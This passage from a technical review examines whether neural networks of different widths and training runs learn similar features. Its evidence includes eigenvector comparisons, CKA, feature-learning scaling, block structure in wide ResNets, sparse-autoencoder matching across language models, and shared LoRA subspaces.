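$$c(C_1,C_2) = \frac{\|C_1^{1/2}C_2^{1/2}\|_*}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}\,C_1\;\mathrm{tr}\,C_2}}, \qquad S = \frac{c(C_1,C_2)-c_{\text{rot}}}{c_{\text{res}}-c_{\text{rot}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{rot}}$, the chance level, is the score of $C_1$ against a randomly rotated copy of itself. The upper reference, $c_{\text{res}}$, is the score of $C_1$ against an estimate of itself from a fresh random sample of neurons. A value of 1 therefore means the two layers agree as well as a finite number of neurons allows.

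The leading eigenvectors agreed closely between networks that differed only in their random start. They also agreed over many layers between networks trained on different images, including two sets of 100 ImageNet classes with no class in common. Agreement faded in the deeper layers, where each network has to separate its own classes. The plots of individual eigenvectors support less precise conclusions than the summary score. Their colour scale reaches its darkest value at five times the chance level, which in 512 dimensions is a cosine of 0.22, so a cosine of 0.3 looks the same as one of 0.9.

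Changing the kind of label had a much larger effect. $S$ was only about 0.2 between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels for the same ImageNet images, so the images alone don't determine these eigenvectors. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels had similar eigenvectors up to about the fifth layer. Guth and Ménard conclude that the two kinds of task lead to two different, internally consistent encodings. However, the random-label networks trained four times as long, which may account for some of the difference.

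The spatial patterns, by contrast, hardly depended on the labels. This fits what Maennel and colleagues found when they related first-layer filters to the principal components of image patches. Guth and colleagues had earlier found something similar for the channel weights. The principal components of a layer's input activations captured nearly as much of the next layer's weight variance as the best possible basis, especially in early layers. At least for early layers, comparing two networks' top eigenvectors therefore requires the previous section's control against the images' own components.

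Kaushik and colleagues extended this line of work to hundreds of models in 2025. Their most relevant test used nine ResNet-50s, each trained from scratch on a different dataset. Restricting the networks to a shared subspace of weights lowered their mean accuracy from 81.00 to 77.91 percent. In a larger test, they estimated a 16-dimensional subspace from about 500 vision transformers (image models with a design borrowed from language models). When they projected five models not used in the estimate onto this subspace, accuracy fell from 91.3 to 87.8 percent.

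These results support the claim that networks with the same architecture use similar weight directions for different images. But many of the models in Kaushik and colleagues' larger collections were fine-tuned from common pretrained weights, and that shared start could explain their similarity. The nine ResNets avoid that problem, but by Kaushik and colleagues' own quality score, so small a collection is a poor basis for estimating the subspace. They also compare only models with the same architecture, because they know of no method for comparing such subspaces between architectures, so their evidence doesn't show whether networks of different widths use similar directions.

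### Scaling a network so that it still learns features

When researchers widen a network, they must decide how to adjust its initial weights and learning rates. Suppose the output is a sum of contributions from $d$ neurons, multiplied by $1/\sqrt d$. If training shifts every contribution by $\delta$ in the direction that reduces the error, the output changes by $\sqrt d\,\delta$. With 10,000 neurons, a shift of 0.01 in each contribution changes the output by 1. A very wide network can therefore fit its data while each neuron barely changes, so it keeps the random features it started with.

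If the factor is $1/d$ instead, the output changes by $\delta$, and the neurons must change by the same amount at every width. Feature-learning scaling, also called the maximal update parameterization, extends this idea to deep networks. It sets the initial size and learning rate of each layer's weights so that the layer's features change by a comparable amount at any width.

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, directly compared different widths to test whether networks scaled in this way become alike. They trained mostly on data that did not repeat, and measured the loss, the outputs for individual test examples and the hidden layers. They called a quantity consistent if its values stayed within a small interval beyond some width.

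On CIFAR-5m, a dataset of five million small images, networks with a width of about 128 were essentially consistent with wider ones for a full pass through the data. Consistency required a width of about 512 on ImageNet, over four passes with heavy random alteration of the images, and about 4,000 on a text dataset. The networks agreed even in their outputs for single test images, which is stronger evidence of consistency than equal accuracy. The distribution of neurons' inputs in the final block of a ResNet-18 also changed shape in the same way at every width during training.

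To compare hidden layers, Vyas and colleagues averaged the Gram matrices of eight ResNet-18s at each width and used CKA to measure their similarity to the widest networks. Similarity rose with width. Averaging removes much of what is peculiar to one run, so this result describes a typical network of each width, and individual runs may still differ. CKA can also rise with width by chance, as Gröger and colleagues' later work on calibration indicates, although this problem doesn't affect the results for outputs on single images.

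Agreement broke down with longer training on harder tasks. On ImageNet and text, networks of all widths began with nearly the same loss, and then the narrow ones fell behind one after another. Wider networks stayed together longer. After a fixed amount of training, the loss followed

$$\text{loss} = A\,d^{-\beta} + D$$

very closely, with constants $A$, $\beta$ and $D$ fitted to each task. Such a curve suggests that the networks approach a limit, but $\beta$ was well away from 1, the value that the standard theory of small corrections to infinite width predicts. Vyas and colleagues also limit their claim to a fixed training time. If training time grows together with width, the networks might not approach the same limit.

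Training repeatedly on the same images caused other differences between networks of different widths. After many passes over 200,000 images, the training loss still depended on width at the largest widths tested, although the test loss did not. With 50,000 images, half of them mislabelled, some groups of narrow networks outperformed groups of wider ones when Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs within each group.

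### The bias of narrow networks

A narrow network can differ from a wide one because of its random initialization, or because narrow networks all differ from wide ones in the same way. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes the effect of initialization, which Vyas and colleagues call variance, and leaves the bias of narrower width. On the harder tasks, the bias was much larger than the variance, and a single wide network did better than an average of many narrow ones.

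Similarly, the 30-wide digit classifiers apparently resembled each other more than they resembled the 300-wide one. More runs at width 30 would have made the average more precise, but not higher.

Vyas and colleagues traced the bias to eigenvectors. They used the neural tangent kernel, a table of how a small training step on one example changes the network's output for another. If the kernel stays fixed during training, its eigenfunctions (eigenvectors with a value for every possible input) are learned independently of each other, and the loss after time $t$ is

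$$L(t) = \sum_k a_k^2\,e^{-2\lambda_k t},$$

where $a_k^2$ is the part of the target that lies along the $k$-th eigenfunction. Suppose two networks both have eigenvalues 1 and 0.1. The wide one has 90 percent of the target along the first eigenfunction and the narrow one has 80 percent. At $t=2$, the wide network's loss is 0.08 and the narrow one's is 0.15, although their eigenvalues are identical.

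In small networks trained on an artificial task, the eigenvalues hardly depended on width, but in the narrow networks more of the target lay along eigenfunctions that are slow to learn. Kernels computed from the trained CIFAR-5m networks differed in the same way, though this evidence is less direct because those networks' kernels had changed during training. Similar eigenvalues therefore don't imply that two networks have similar eigenvectors.

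Other evidence suggests that narrow networks also lack some features that wide ones have. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, trained convolutional digit classifiers with 20 or 2,048 neurons in the layer before the output. Both reached 99.0 percent accuracy. They grouped the hidden vectors of many images and generated a picture to activate each group. In the wide network, closed 4s, 2s with a loop, and 7s with a crossbar each formed their own group. None of these distinctions was visible in the narrow network.

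The pictures depend on the method used to flatten the hidden space into two dimensions and on the viewer's judgement. A second experiment gives numerical evidence that the extra information is useful. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks on one task, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on a new task. Width hardly affected accuracy on the original task, but wider networks were more accurate on the new one. In the digit version, they kept the number of weights constant by making narrow networks deeper, with up to 20 hidden layers of 250 neurons compared with one layer of 2,000. Depth may therefore account for part of the difference. In a version with photographs, they varied the width of the layer before the output, and accuracy on the new task again rose with width.

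A wide network could contain all the features of a narrow one and others as well. A best-match score would then depend on which network the search starts from. Neither of Gilboa and Gur-Ari's experiments tests whether the narrow network's features recur in the wide one.

### A dominant component that differs between runs

The main counterexample to the idea that the top eigenvector is the most universal comes from a 2020 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which compares both runs and widths. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 300 passes through the data, with depths from 14 to 164 and up to ten times the standard number of channels. They ran each configuration ten times to compare hidden layers using CKA.

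In the widest and deepest networks, many consecutive layers had almost the same representation, a pattern called the block structure. The first principal component explained most of the variance in these layers and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. But its responses to the test images differed between training runs, so CKA between the blocks of two runs was low. Smaller networks had no such component, and their corresponding layers were similar across runs.

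Among networks with similar accuracy but different widths and depths, layers at the same relative depth also resembled each other if neither network had a block, but layers inside a block did not resemble those of the other network. The features that Nguyen and colleagues describe as shared come from layers outside the blocks, so it's unclear whether the weaker components inside a block also agree between runs.

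Whether the block appeared depended on a network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues reduced the number of training images while keeping the architecture fixed, the block appeared in narrower networks that had lacked it. The dominant component also seemed to contribute little to classification. Inside the block, a simple classifier trained on each layer's output hardly improved from one layer to the next, and deleting parts of the network reduced accuracy only slightly. Large variance is therefore a poor indicator of a component's importance in these layers.

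In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the first component to a small group of images whose projections onto it were orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images all had blue backgrounds in one run of a 164-layer network and white backgrounds in another run of the same architecture. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly, but plain white images did not. The second network showed the opposite pattern.

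A few images can determine the top eigenvector. Suppose 5 percent of the images produce hidden vectors 20 times as long as the others, all pointing the same way. Their direction then accounts for about 95 percent of the variance, and the top eigenvector of the Gram matrix mostly marks which images belong to this group. If a different 5 percent of the images produce the long vectors in a second network, the cosine between the two top eigenvectors is about $-0.05$. CKA is then close to zero even if the two networks represent all the other images in the same way.

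When Nguyen and colleagues left the 10 percent most dominant images out of the comparison, the block disappeared in all three runs they examined, as this account predicts. In one run, leaving out 1 percent was enough. The block was visible after the first pass through the data and changed little after about the twentieth, but the dominant images kept changing until much later.

Nguyen and colleagues also found ways to reduce or eliminate the block. Randomly altering the colours of training images reduced it. Penalizing a first component that explained more than 20 percent of a layer's variance eliminated it without loss of accuracy. Shake-Shake regularization, which randomly mixes parallel branches of a network, also eliminated it, and starting from a network pretrained on other data made it weaker. The last three methods also made separate runs more similar. So width doesn't inevitably make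 runs disagree, though they do disagree under a common way of training. Nguyen and colleagues restrict their conclusions mainly to large networks trained on fairly small datasets.

Digit classifiers trained without noise had a similar problem with outlying pixels. In both cases a strong eigenvector reflected an incidental property of the images, and a change in training weakened it. The digit experiments that found high agreement used both noise and weight decay, so they don't show that the top eigenvectors would agree without them.

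### Reasons for the apparent conflict

The studies differ in what they varied and in what they ranked.

| Study | Differences between the networks | Widths | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guth and colleagues | random start, width | 64-fold range | aligned hidden vectors and weight covariances |
| Guth and Ménard | random start, images, labels | one set of widths | aligned eigenvectors of weight covariances |
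| Vyas and colleagues | random start, width | consistent from about 128, 512 or 4,000, depending on the task | outputs, and CKA of averaged Gram matrices |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2020 | random start, width, depth | 1 to 10 times the standard | CKA between individual networks |

The amount of data probably explains much of the disagreement between the last two studies. A full pass through CIFAR-5m uses five million different images once each. Nguyen and colleagues' networks made 300 passes over the same 50,000 images, about 15 million in total, changed only by small shifts and flips. When they trained networks on fewer images, the block also appeared in narrower networks, which supports this explanation. Vyas and colleagues also found that repeating data weakened the agreement between networks of different widths.

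The data can't be the whole explanation, because Guth and colleagues also found convergence with CIFAR-10. Their scattering networks had only seven hidden layers and used fixed spatial filters, so training could change less of the network. Nguyen and colleagues' networks had at least 14 layers, and the narrow ones showed the block only when they were much deeper than that.

Scaling may matter too. In small networks on a simple task, Vyas and colleagues found that loss curves agreed closely across widths under feature-learning scaling but not under standard scaling. Yet Guth and colleagues used standard scaling without adjusting the learning rate to the width, and their hidden layers still converged. Feature-learning scaling therefore isn't necessary for agreement between networks, at least in shallow ones over the widths they tried. These experiments don't show whether it would prevent the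 dominant component in deep networks.

The measures also respond differently to a component that is unique to one run. When such a component dominates, CKA between two individual networks falls sharply, whereas averaging Gram matrices over eight runs, or weight covariances over ten, dilutes it. A network could also have an unusual top eigenvector in its Gram matrix but ordinary ones in its weight covariances, although Guth and colleagues found that the leading weight eigenvectors tend to follow the leading components of the activations. If that also holds in networks with a block, their top weight eigenvectors would differ between runs too. Computing aligned weight covariances for the wide ResNets, with and without the dominant images in the alignment, would test this.

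Guth and colleagues found a relative error of about 1 in the last layers of the ImageNet ResNet-18. A dominant component that differed between networks could produce such an error, but so could many small differences. Here too, measuring the share of variance in the first component would help tell these explanations apart.

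## Results from language models of different sizes

Language models read text instead of pixels, which limits how far the methods for the digit classifier carry over. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary, and different models may use different tokenizers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feedforward layers. Attention layers bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and feedforward layers then process each token's hidden vector separately. A bilinear layer can replace the feedforward layer.

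### Tokens as shared coordinates

We can represent a token by a vector $x$ with one entry for each vocabulary item, which is 1 for the token itself and 0 elsewhere. Then $Ex$ is that token's column of the embedding. An eigenvector $v_i$ of a first-layer interaction matrix pulls back to $p_i = E^Tv_i$ as before, and entry $t$ of $p_i$ is the response of $v_i$ to token $t$. Models that share a vocabulary give vectors $p_i$ of the same length, whatever their widths. But if one tokenizer keeps "unhappy" whole and another splits it into "un" and "happy", the entries no longer correspond. One could then compare only the tokens that both vocabularies contain.

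Weighting by the data is simpler than it was for pixels. Only one entry of $x$ is nonzero, so the average of $xx^T$ is a diagonal matrix of token frequencies $f_t$, and the weighted similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_t f_t\,p_t\,p'_t}{\sqrt{\sum_t f_t\,p_t^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t f_t\,p_t'^2}}.$$

Rare tokens have little effect on the score, which helps because training changes their embeddings less. But a few very common tokens, such as "the", can dominate it.

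Even in the first layer, these vectors capture less of the computation than their pixel counterparts do. For a single token, $x^TMx$ is the diagonal entry $M_{tt}$, so two matrices with the same diagonal give the same output for every single token, even if their eigenvectors differ. The other entries matter only after attention mixes in information from other tokens. An attention head that copies from an earlier token multiplies that token's embedding by a matrix $A$, so the pulled-back vector for the copied token is $E^TA^Tv_i$. A full comparison would need one pulled-back vector for the current token and another for each head.

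In later layers, the hidden vector depends on all the preceding text through attention weights and earlier layers, so no fixed matrix maps it back to the tokens. We can still give both models the same text and compare the activations along their hidden directions, as with Gram matrices. This too is easiest when the tokenizers match, because the activations then line up token by token.

### Learning more features than dimensions

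The digit classifier has ten labelled outputs to decompose, but a layer in the middle of a language model has none. Researchers often find candidate features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that they train on the hidden vectors of a larger one. It computes

$$z = \sigma(W_eh+b), \qquad \hat h = W_dz,$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Training makes $\hat h$ close to $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the hidden space, and the matching entry of $z$ measures how active that feature is. The columns together form the SAE's dictionary.

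A $d$-wide layer has at most $d$ perpendicular eigenvectors, but a dictionary can have many more features, at any angle to each other. For example, if each hidden vector lies along one of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and all three are equally common, the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity. Every direction in the plane is then an eigenvector, so the eigendecomposition cannot identify the original three. A sparse dictionary can recover them, because each hidden vector needs only one active feature.

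The drawback is that training an SAE starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on one model may produce different dictionaries.

### Low-rank outputs in three bilinear models

Pearce and colleagues combined the two methods on three bilinear language models, at about two thirds of each model's depth. They trained SAEs, took each SAE feature of a layer's output as the output direction, and computed the eigenvectors of its interaction matrix.

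| Model | Layers | Parameters | Training text | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ts-tiny | 6 | about 33 million | TinyStories, simple children's stories | custom, 4,096 tokens |
| fw-small | 12 | 162 million | FineWeb, web pages | Mixtral |
| fw-medium | 16 | 335 million | FineWeb, web pages | Mixtral |

They then tried to predict each feature's activation from its top eigenvectors alone. On inputs where the feature was active, predictions from one eigenvector had an average correlation of about 0.65 with the true activation. With two eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features.

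One of their examples, which they say they picked by hand, shows why two eigenvectors are often needed. A feature in ts-tiny becomes active on words like "not" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good". It depends mainly on the product of two quantities: the strength $a$ of a negation and the strength $b$ of negative sentiment. A product has two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign:

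$$ab = \tfrac12\left(\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac12\left(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}\right)^2.$$

The two terms cancel when only $a$ or only $b$ is present. Pearce and colleagues found outlying eigenvalues of 0.62 and $-0.66$, which nearly fit this pattern. Using only their two eigenvectors gave a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. Because the two eigenvalues are so close in absolute value, positive and negative eigenvalues need separate lists here too.

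Pearce and colleagues did not compare the language models' eigenvectors across sizes. Their results show that a few eigenvectors are enough in models of three sizes, much as the truncation curves did for digits, but they do not show whether the eigenvectors respond to the same things. The two FineWeb models would suit such a comparison because they share a tokenizer and a training dataset. Researchers would first have to match the two models' dictionaries to decide which output feature of the small model corresponds to which output feature of the large one.

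### Matching dictionaries across model sizes

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) did this kind of matching in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. The model pairs that differed in size were Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m (widths 512 and 768) and Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B (widths 2,304 and 3,584). The SAEs had 32,768 features for the Pythia models and 16,384 for the Gemma models. The models in each pair share a tokenizer.

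They ran both models on the same web text, about 30,000 tokens for Pythia and 22,500 for Gemma. Using the best-match rule, they paired each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with it. They then removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and pairs whose five strongest tokens had no keyword in common. They also removed matches in which several features had the same partner and, unless they stated otherwise, pairs with a correlation below 0.1. Between 10 and 30 percent of the pairs remained, typically about 20 percent.

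That 20 percent is not an estimate of how many features the models share, because the filters can remove good matches, such as two features that both respond to commas, and keep accidental ones. For example, a feature that is active on only one token in the sample correlates perfectly with any other feature active only on that token.

Lan and colleagues then asked whether the remaining features are arranged similarly in both models. They put the decoder vectors of the paired features in the same order and compared the two matrices with SVCCA. They also used representational similarity analysis (RSA), which computes the distances between all pairs of features within each model and correlates the two sets of distances. As a control, they shuffled the pairing.

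Layers near the middle of the models matched best. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 after shuffling, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004. In the Pythia comparison, nearly all the layer pairs also scored significantly higher than their shuffled versions, except those involving the first layer of either model.

The shuffled scores are a clue to what the SVCCA values measure. Lan and colleagues also scored small groups of features that share a subject. With $n$ features, two unrelated directions have an average absolute correlation of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi(n-1))}$, by the same formula as for random directions.

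| Subject (Pythia, layers 3 and 5) | Features | SVCCA | Shuffled SVCCA | Formula for one pair of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The close match suggests that each score depends on only one leading component per model, because averaging several fitted canonical correlations would raise the chance level above what this formula gives. If so, 0.70 means that the strongest direction among the features' decoder vectors is similar in the two Gemma models, but it is little evidence about the thousands of other dimensions. The much lower RSA score, which uses all the distances, supports this interpretation.

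Lan and colleagues also ran a harder control than shuffling. They compared SAEs trained on the real Pythia-70m with SAEs trained on a copy in which all weights except the embedding were random. Similarity was very low, and only about 1 percent of pairs survived the filters, which is evidence that training produces most of the agreement. However, they trained these SAEs on much less data than the public ones, and SAEs of this kind kept only 2 to 4 percent of pairs in other comparisons. The drop caused by random weights is therefore smaller than a comparison with the usual 20 percent would suggest.

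### Separating the dictionary from the model

When SAE dictionaries from two models differ, the models may have different features, or the SAEs may have learned different subsets of the same features. Training two SAEs on a single model isolates the second cause. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features appeared in both dictionaries.

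Paulo and Belrose observed the same problem in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs. SAEs that use ReLU and a penalty on total activation were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, even at equal sparsity. They conclude that a dictionary is useful for decomposing the hidden space but shouldn't count as a complete list of the features a model uses.

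A simple model shows how this affects comparisons between sizes. Suppose an SAE finds each of a model's features with probability $q$, independently of other SAEs, and a fraction $u$ of the features also exist in a second model. Then

$$\text{share matched within one model} = q, \qquad \text{share matched between models} = qu.$$

If $q$ is 0.3, even two identical models will match on only 30 percent of their features. A match of 15 percent between a small and a large model would then mean that they share half their features. Dividing the 15 percent by the 30 percent gives $u$, but only if all features are equally easy to find. If SAEs find frequent features more reliably than rare ones, and models are also more likely to share frequent features, the ratio will be too high.

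Lan and colleagues' results include comparisons of both kinds, though with different SAEs.

| Comparison | Pairs kept | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, layers 11 and 21 | 10 to 30 percent in most comparisons | 0.70 |
| Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version | about 50 percent | 0.84 |
| Pythia-70m, two SAE runs | 2 to 4 percent for SAEs of this kind | 0.38 on average for the same layer |
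| One-layer TinyStories model, two SAE runs | about 80 percent | 0.94 |

Two SAEs trained on the same model, Pythia-70m, agreed less than SAEs trained on two Gemma models of different sizes. Differences between models can't explain the lower agreement between the Pythia SAEs. Lan and colleagues attribute these SAEs' poor results to their training on only 100 million tokens of text, compared with about 8 billion for public SAEs for the same model. Measuring the effect of model size would require training several equally good SAEs on each model and comparing the scores within and between models.

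Pearce and colleagues' low-rank results are also sensitive to SAE quality. They trained five SAEs on one layer of fw-medium, each for twice as long as the one before. The average correlation between a feature's activation and its two-eigenvector approximation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the language model's weights did not change. The SAEs' reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. Comparing two language models through SAEs of unequal quality could therefore make one model's features look simpler when only the SAEs differ. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its subtitle, "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

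### A shared subspace among models of one shape

Kaushik and colleagues compare weights directly instead of using dictionaries. Besides the image models from the previous section, they analysed 50 LLaMA-3-8B models, 177 GPT-2 models, a set of Flan-T5 models and 500 Mistral-7B adapters, each trained for a different language task. This type of adapter, called a LoRA, keeps the original weight matrix fixed and adds a low-rank product $BA$ to it.

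The adapters have rank 16, so in each layer an adapter has 16 vectors in each of its two factors. Kaushik and colleagues stacked the vectors from all 500 adapters, subtracted their average and computed the principal components. They report that 16 or fewer components held most of the variance in every layer. For Flan-T5, they kept enough components to explain 90 percent of the variance, which reduced the storage for the analysed matrices by 85 percent.

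The researchers' best evidence comes from nine tasks that they left out when they computed the components. They projected the adapters for these tasks onto the shared subspace and measured how well the model's answers overlapped with reference answers. The original adapters scored 73.7, while the projected ones scored 55.8 when the subspace came from 50 other adapters and 72.3 when it came from 450. In a related test, adapters rebuilt from the leftover components did far worse. So adapters for new tasks lie mostly in directions that other adapters already use.

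However, all 500 adapters modify the same pretrained model, so they share its hidden coordinates from the start. The stored factors $B$ and $A$ are also not unique, because $BR$ and $R^{-1}A$ give the same product for any invertible matrix $R$. The same freedom changed the pulled-back eigenvectors of the digit classifier. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge this non-uniqueness and suggest analysing the product $BA$ instead.

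The shared starting point matters even more for the complete LLaMA models, which are fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model. Each model's weight matrix is $W_0 + \Delta_m$, where $W_0$ is the pretrained matrix and $\Delta_m$ is the small change from fine-tuning. Stacking 50 such matrices gives almost the same principal components as $W_0$ alone, so a shared subspace would appear even if the changes had nothing in common. Subtracting the average model entry by entry would remove $W_0$, but Kaushik and colleagues subtract one average per feature, which leaves most of $W_0$ in place.

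In an appendix, they give a sufficient condition for two networks trained on separate samples of the same data to have similar weight subspaces. The main assumption is that training makes each layer's dominant weight subspace equal to the top eigenspace of the covariance of that layer's inputs. Let $d_\ell$ be the sine of the largest principal angle between the two networks' subspaces at layer $\ell$. Let $\varepsilon$ bound the sampling error in the covariances, let $\delta$ be their eigengap, and suppose that the covariances at one layer differ by at most $L$ times the subspace difference at the layer below. Applying the Davis–Kahan theorem layer by layer gives

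$$d_1 \le \frac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}, \qquad d_\ell \le \frac{2}{\delta}\left(2\varepsilon + L\,d_{\ell-1}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $L = 0.1$, the bound is 0.08 at the first layer and never exceeds 0.14, however deep the network is. With $L = 0.5$, it grows over the next three layers to 0.24, 0.56 and then an uninformative 1.2.

The main assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it ties both networks to the data's eigenvectors. It has some support in image networks, where Guth and colleagues found that the principal components of a layer's inputs capture much of the next layer's weight variance. But Kaushik and colleagues say that establishing the assumption for nonlinear networks in general is an open problem.

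A less obvious problem is that the condition on $L$ can fail for two copies of the same network that differ only in the order of their hidden neurons, with the next layer adjusted to match. The first-layer subspaces are identical, so $d_1 = 0$, and the condition then requires the second-layer covariances to be identical too. They generally aren't, because their rows and columns are in a different order. The theorem therefore requires networks whose hidden coordinates already agree. Fine-tuned versions of one model satisfy this approximately, but independently trained networks normally don't. The ResNets that Kaushik and colleagues trained from scratch avoid this problem only because the analysis used the filters' spatial patterns, whose coordinates are positions in a small image patch and don't depend on the order of the neurons.

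Different widths are another obstacle, because Kaushik and colleagues' method stacks matrices of identical shape. The weights of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B can't be stacked, since hidden vectors have 2,304 entries in the first model and 3,584 in the second. Agreement among 50 LLaMA models of width 4,096 shows at most that training leads to similar directions at that width and from that starting point. One could compare widths by applying Guth and colleagues' method of aligned weight covariances to two separately trained language models.

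## Whether agreement between top features shows that a representation is unique

The uniqueness claim is that the task and data determine the learned representation, up to stated symmetries such as rotations of the hidden space. Similar top eigenvectors in separately trained networks can suggest a looser version of this claim, that the task has one natural representation and training finds it. For the digit classifiers, an argument for the uniqueness claim would need four premises.

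1. The top eigenvectors agree across runs and widths.
2. They agree more than chance and the statistics of the images would produce on their own.
3. The networks use these eigenvectors to classify digits.
4. The best explanation for the agreement is that the task determines the representation.

Pearce and colleagues don't claim that agreement between top features shows that a representation is unique. That conclusion doesn't follow if something else the networks have in common explains the agreement equally well.

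### How much of each feature two networks share

If two eigenvectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of $c$, one can write

$$p' = c\,p + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;r,$$

where $r$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $p$. The shared part makes up $c^2$ of the squared length of $p'$. A similarity of 0.9 leaves 19 percent unshared, and a similarity of 0.55, the middle of the range for widths 30 and 300, leaves about 70 percent.

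Whether the unshared part matters depends on the images. At $c = 0.9$, the second network's response to an image $x$ is $0.9\,(p\cdot x) + 0.44\,(r\cdot x)$. If the image is proportional to $r$, the first feature doesn't respond and the second responds clearly. But if $r$ consists mostly of leftover random weights on blank pixels, the difference won't show up on ordinary digits. Close eigenvalues and arbitrary hidden coordinates can also lower the similarity between networks that compute almost the same function, so two networks of equal width may agree better than 0.9 suggests.

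Noise is a less convincing explanation for differences between networks of different widths. Suppose every network's top feature were a copy of one natural feature $t$ with its own independent noise. If the top feature's cosine with $t$ is $a$ in wide networks and $b$ in narrow ones, the similarity between top features should be about $a^2$ for two wide networks, $b^2$ for two narrow ones, and $ab$ for one of each. With $a^2 = 0.9$ and $b^2 = 0.8$, $ab$ is about 0.85, well above the 0.5 to 0.6 that Pearce and colleagues measured across widths, though they measured it in a different experiment from the one that gave 0.8.

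Perhaps a 30-dimensional embedding is too small to represent the natural feature, and all narrow networks learn the same approximation to it. If so, the learned representation would depend on width as well as on the task.

The published similarities also cover only the first few eigenvectors. A 300-wide classifier has 300 for each digit, and nobody has shown that the other 290 or so agree. Those hardly affect accuracy, so it is reasonable to limit the claim to the top ones. The claim then covers only the leading part of a representation, and the rest may still affect how the network classifies unusual images.

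Similarities near 0.9 are well above any plausible chance baseline, but no published control distinguishes the digit classifiers' agreement from the agreement that class averages or the principal components of the images would produce.

### Evidence that networks use their top eigenvectors

The truncation experiments showed that a few top eigenvectors per digit are enough for classification. Pearce and colleagues also tested the eigenvectors by building adversarial masks, which are patterns added to an image to make the classifier mistake it for a chosen digit.

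The masks come from the pseudoinverse described earlier, which corrects for the overlap between eigenvectors. If $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, adding $v_1$ to an image raises the response along $v_1$ by 1 but also raises the response along $v_2$ by 0.6. Adding the mask $m_1 = (1, -0.75)$ instead raises only the response along $v_1$, since $v_1\cdot m_1 = 1$ and $v_2\cdot m_1 = 0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. Pearce and colleagues computed masks for the top ten positive eigenvectors from the weights alone, without any training or runs of the classifier.

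One experiment applied masks made from the top three eigenvectors for a digit to a classifier trained with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.15. These masks caused more errors than randomly rearranged versions and made the classifier output the intended digit more often. Similarity scores can't provide this kind of causal evidence.

But masks also work on accidental features, such as the edge-pixel pattern described earlier, from a classifier trained without noise. Pushing an image far enough along any direction with a large eigenvalue will change the score. So the masks show that a feature can influence the answer, but not that ordinary digits activate it or that another network would learn it.

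Building a mask from one network and applying it to another would be a more informative test. Pearce and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues, who found that adversarial examples can exploit patterns that predict the label but are easy to disrupt, which may explain why such examples often fool other models too. If masks built from a 30-wide classifier caused as many errors in a 300-wide one, that would show that both networks respond to the same patterns, without having to pair their eigenvectors.

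### How perpendicular eigenvectors can mix features

Even if a network depends on the space that its top eigenvectors span, the eigenvectors may not be the patterns it detects. Suppose a classifier detects two overlapping strokes $a$ and $b$, each of length 1, with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and computes

$$(a\cdot x)^2 + (b\cdot x)^2.$$

The corresponding matrix $aa^T + bb^T$ has eigenvectors proportional to $a+b$ and $a-b$, with eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. The top eigenvector blends the strokes and has a cosine of 0.89 with each. Every run that computes this function has exactly these two eigenvectors, although no run detects either pattern separately.

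The function doesn't uniquely determine $a$ and $b$ either. For any angle $\theta$, the patterns $\cos\theta\,a + \sin\theta\,b$ and $-\sin\theta\,a + \cos\theta\,b$ give the same sum of squares. The eigendecomposition selects one pair by requiring the two patterns to be perpendicular. Some of the consistency between runs therefore comes from this requirement, which would give reproducible answers whether or not perpendicular patterns are natural for the task.

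Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that some eigenvectors may make sense only together with others, and they expect eigenvectors to mix patterns more when inputs are sparse. If every digit occupied only one quadrant of the image, a single eigenvector would probably contain a separate pattern for each quadrant. Their test with a known solution couldn't reveal such mixing, because that task required only one pattern.

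Someone who thinks the representation is unique can accept that eigenvectors are only a convenient summary of the matrix and still claim that the matrix, or the space spanned by its top eigenvectors, is the same in every run. This claim differs from saying that the individual eigenvectors are unique, and it needs different evidence.

### Recovering the eigenvectors from the scores
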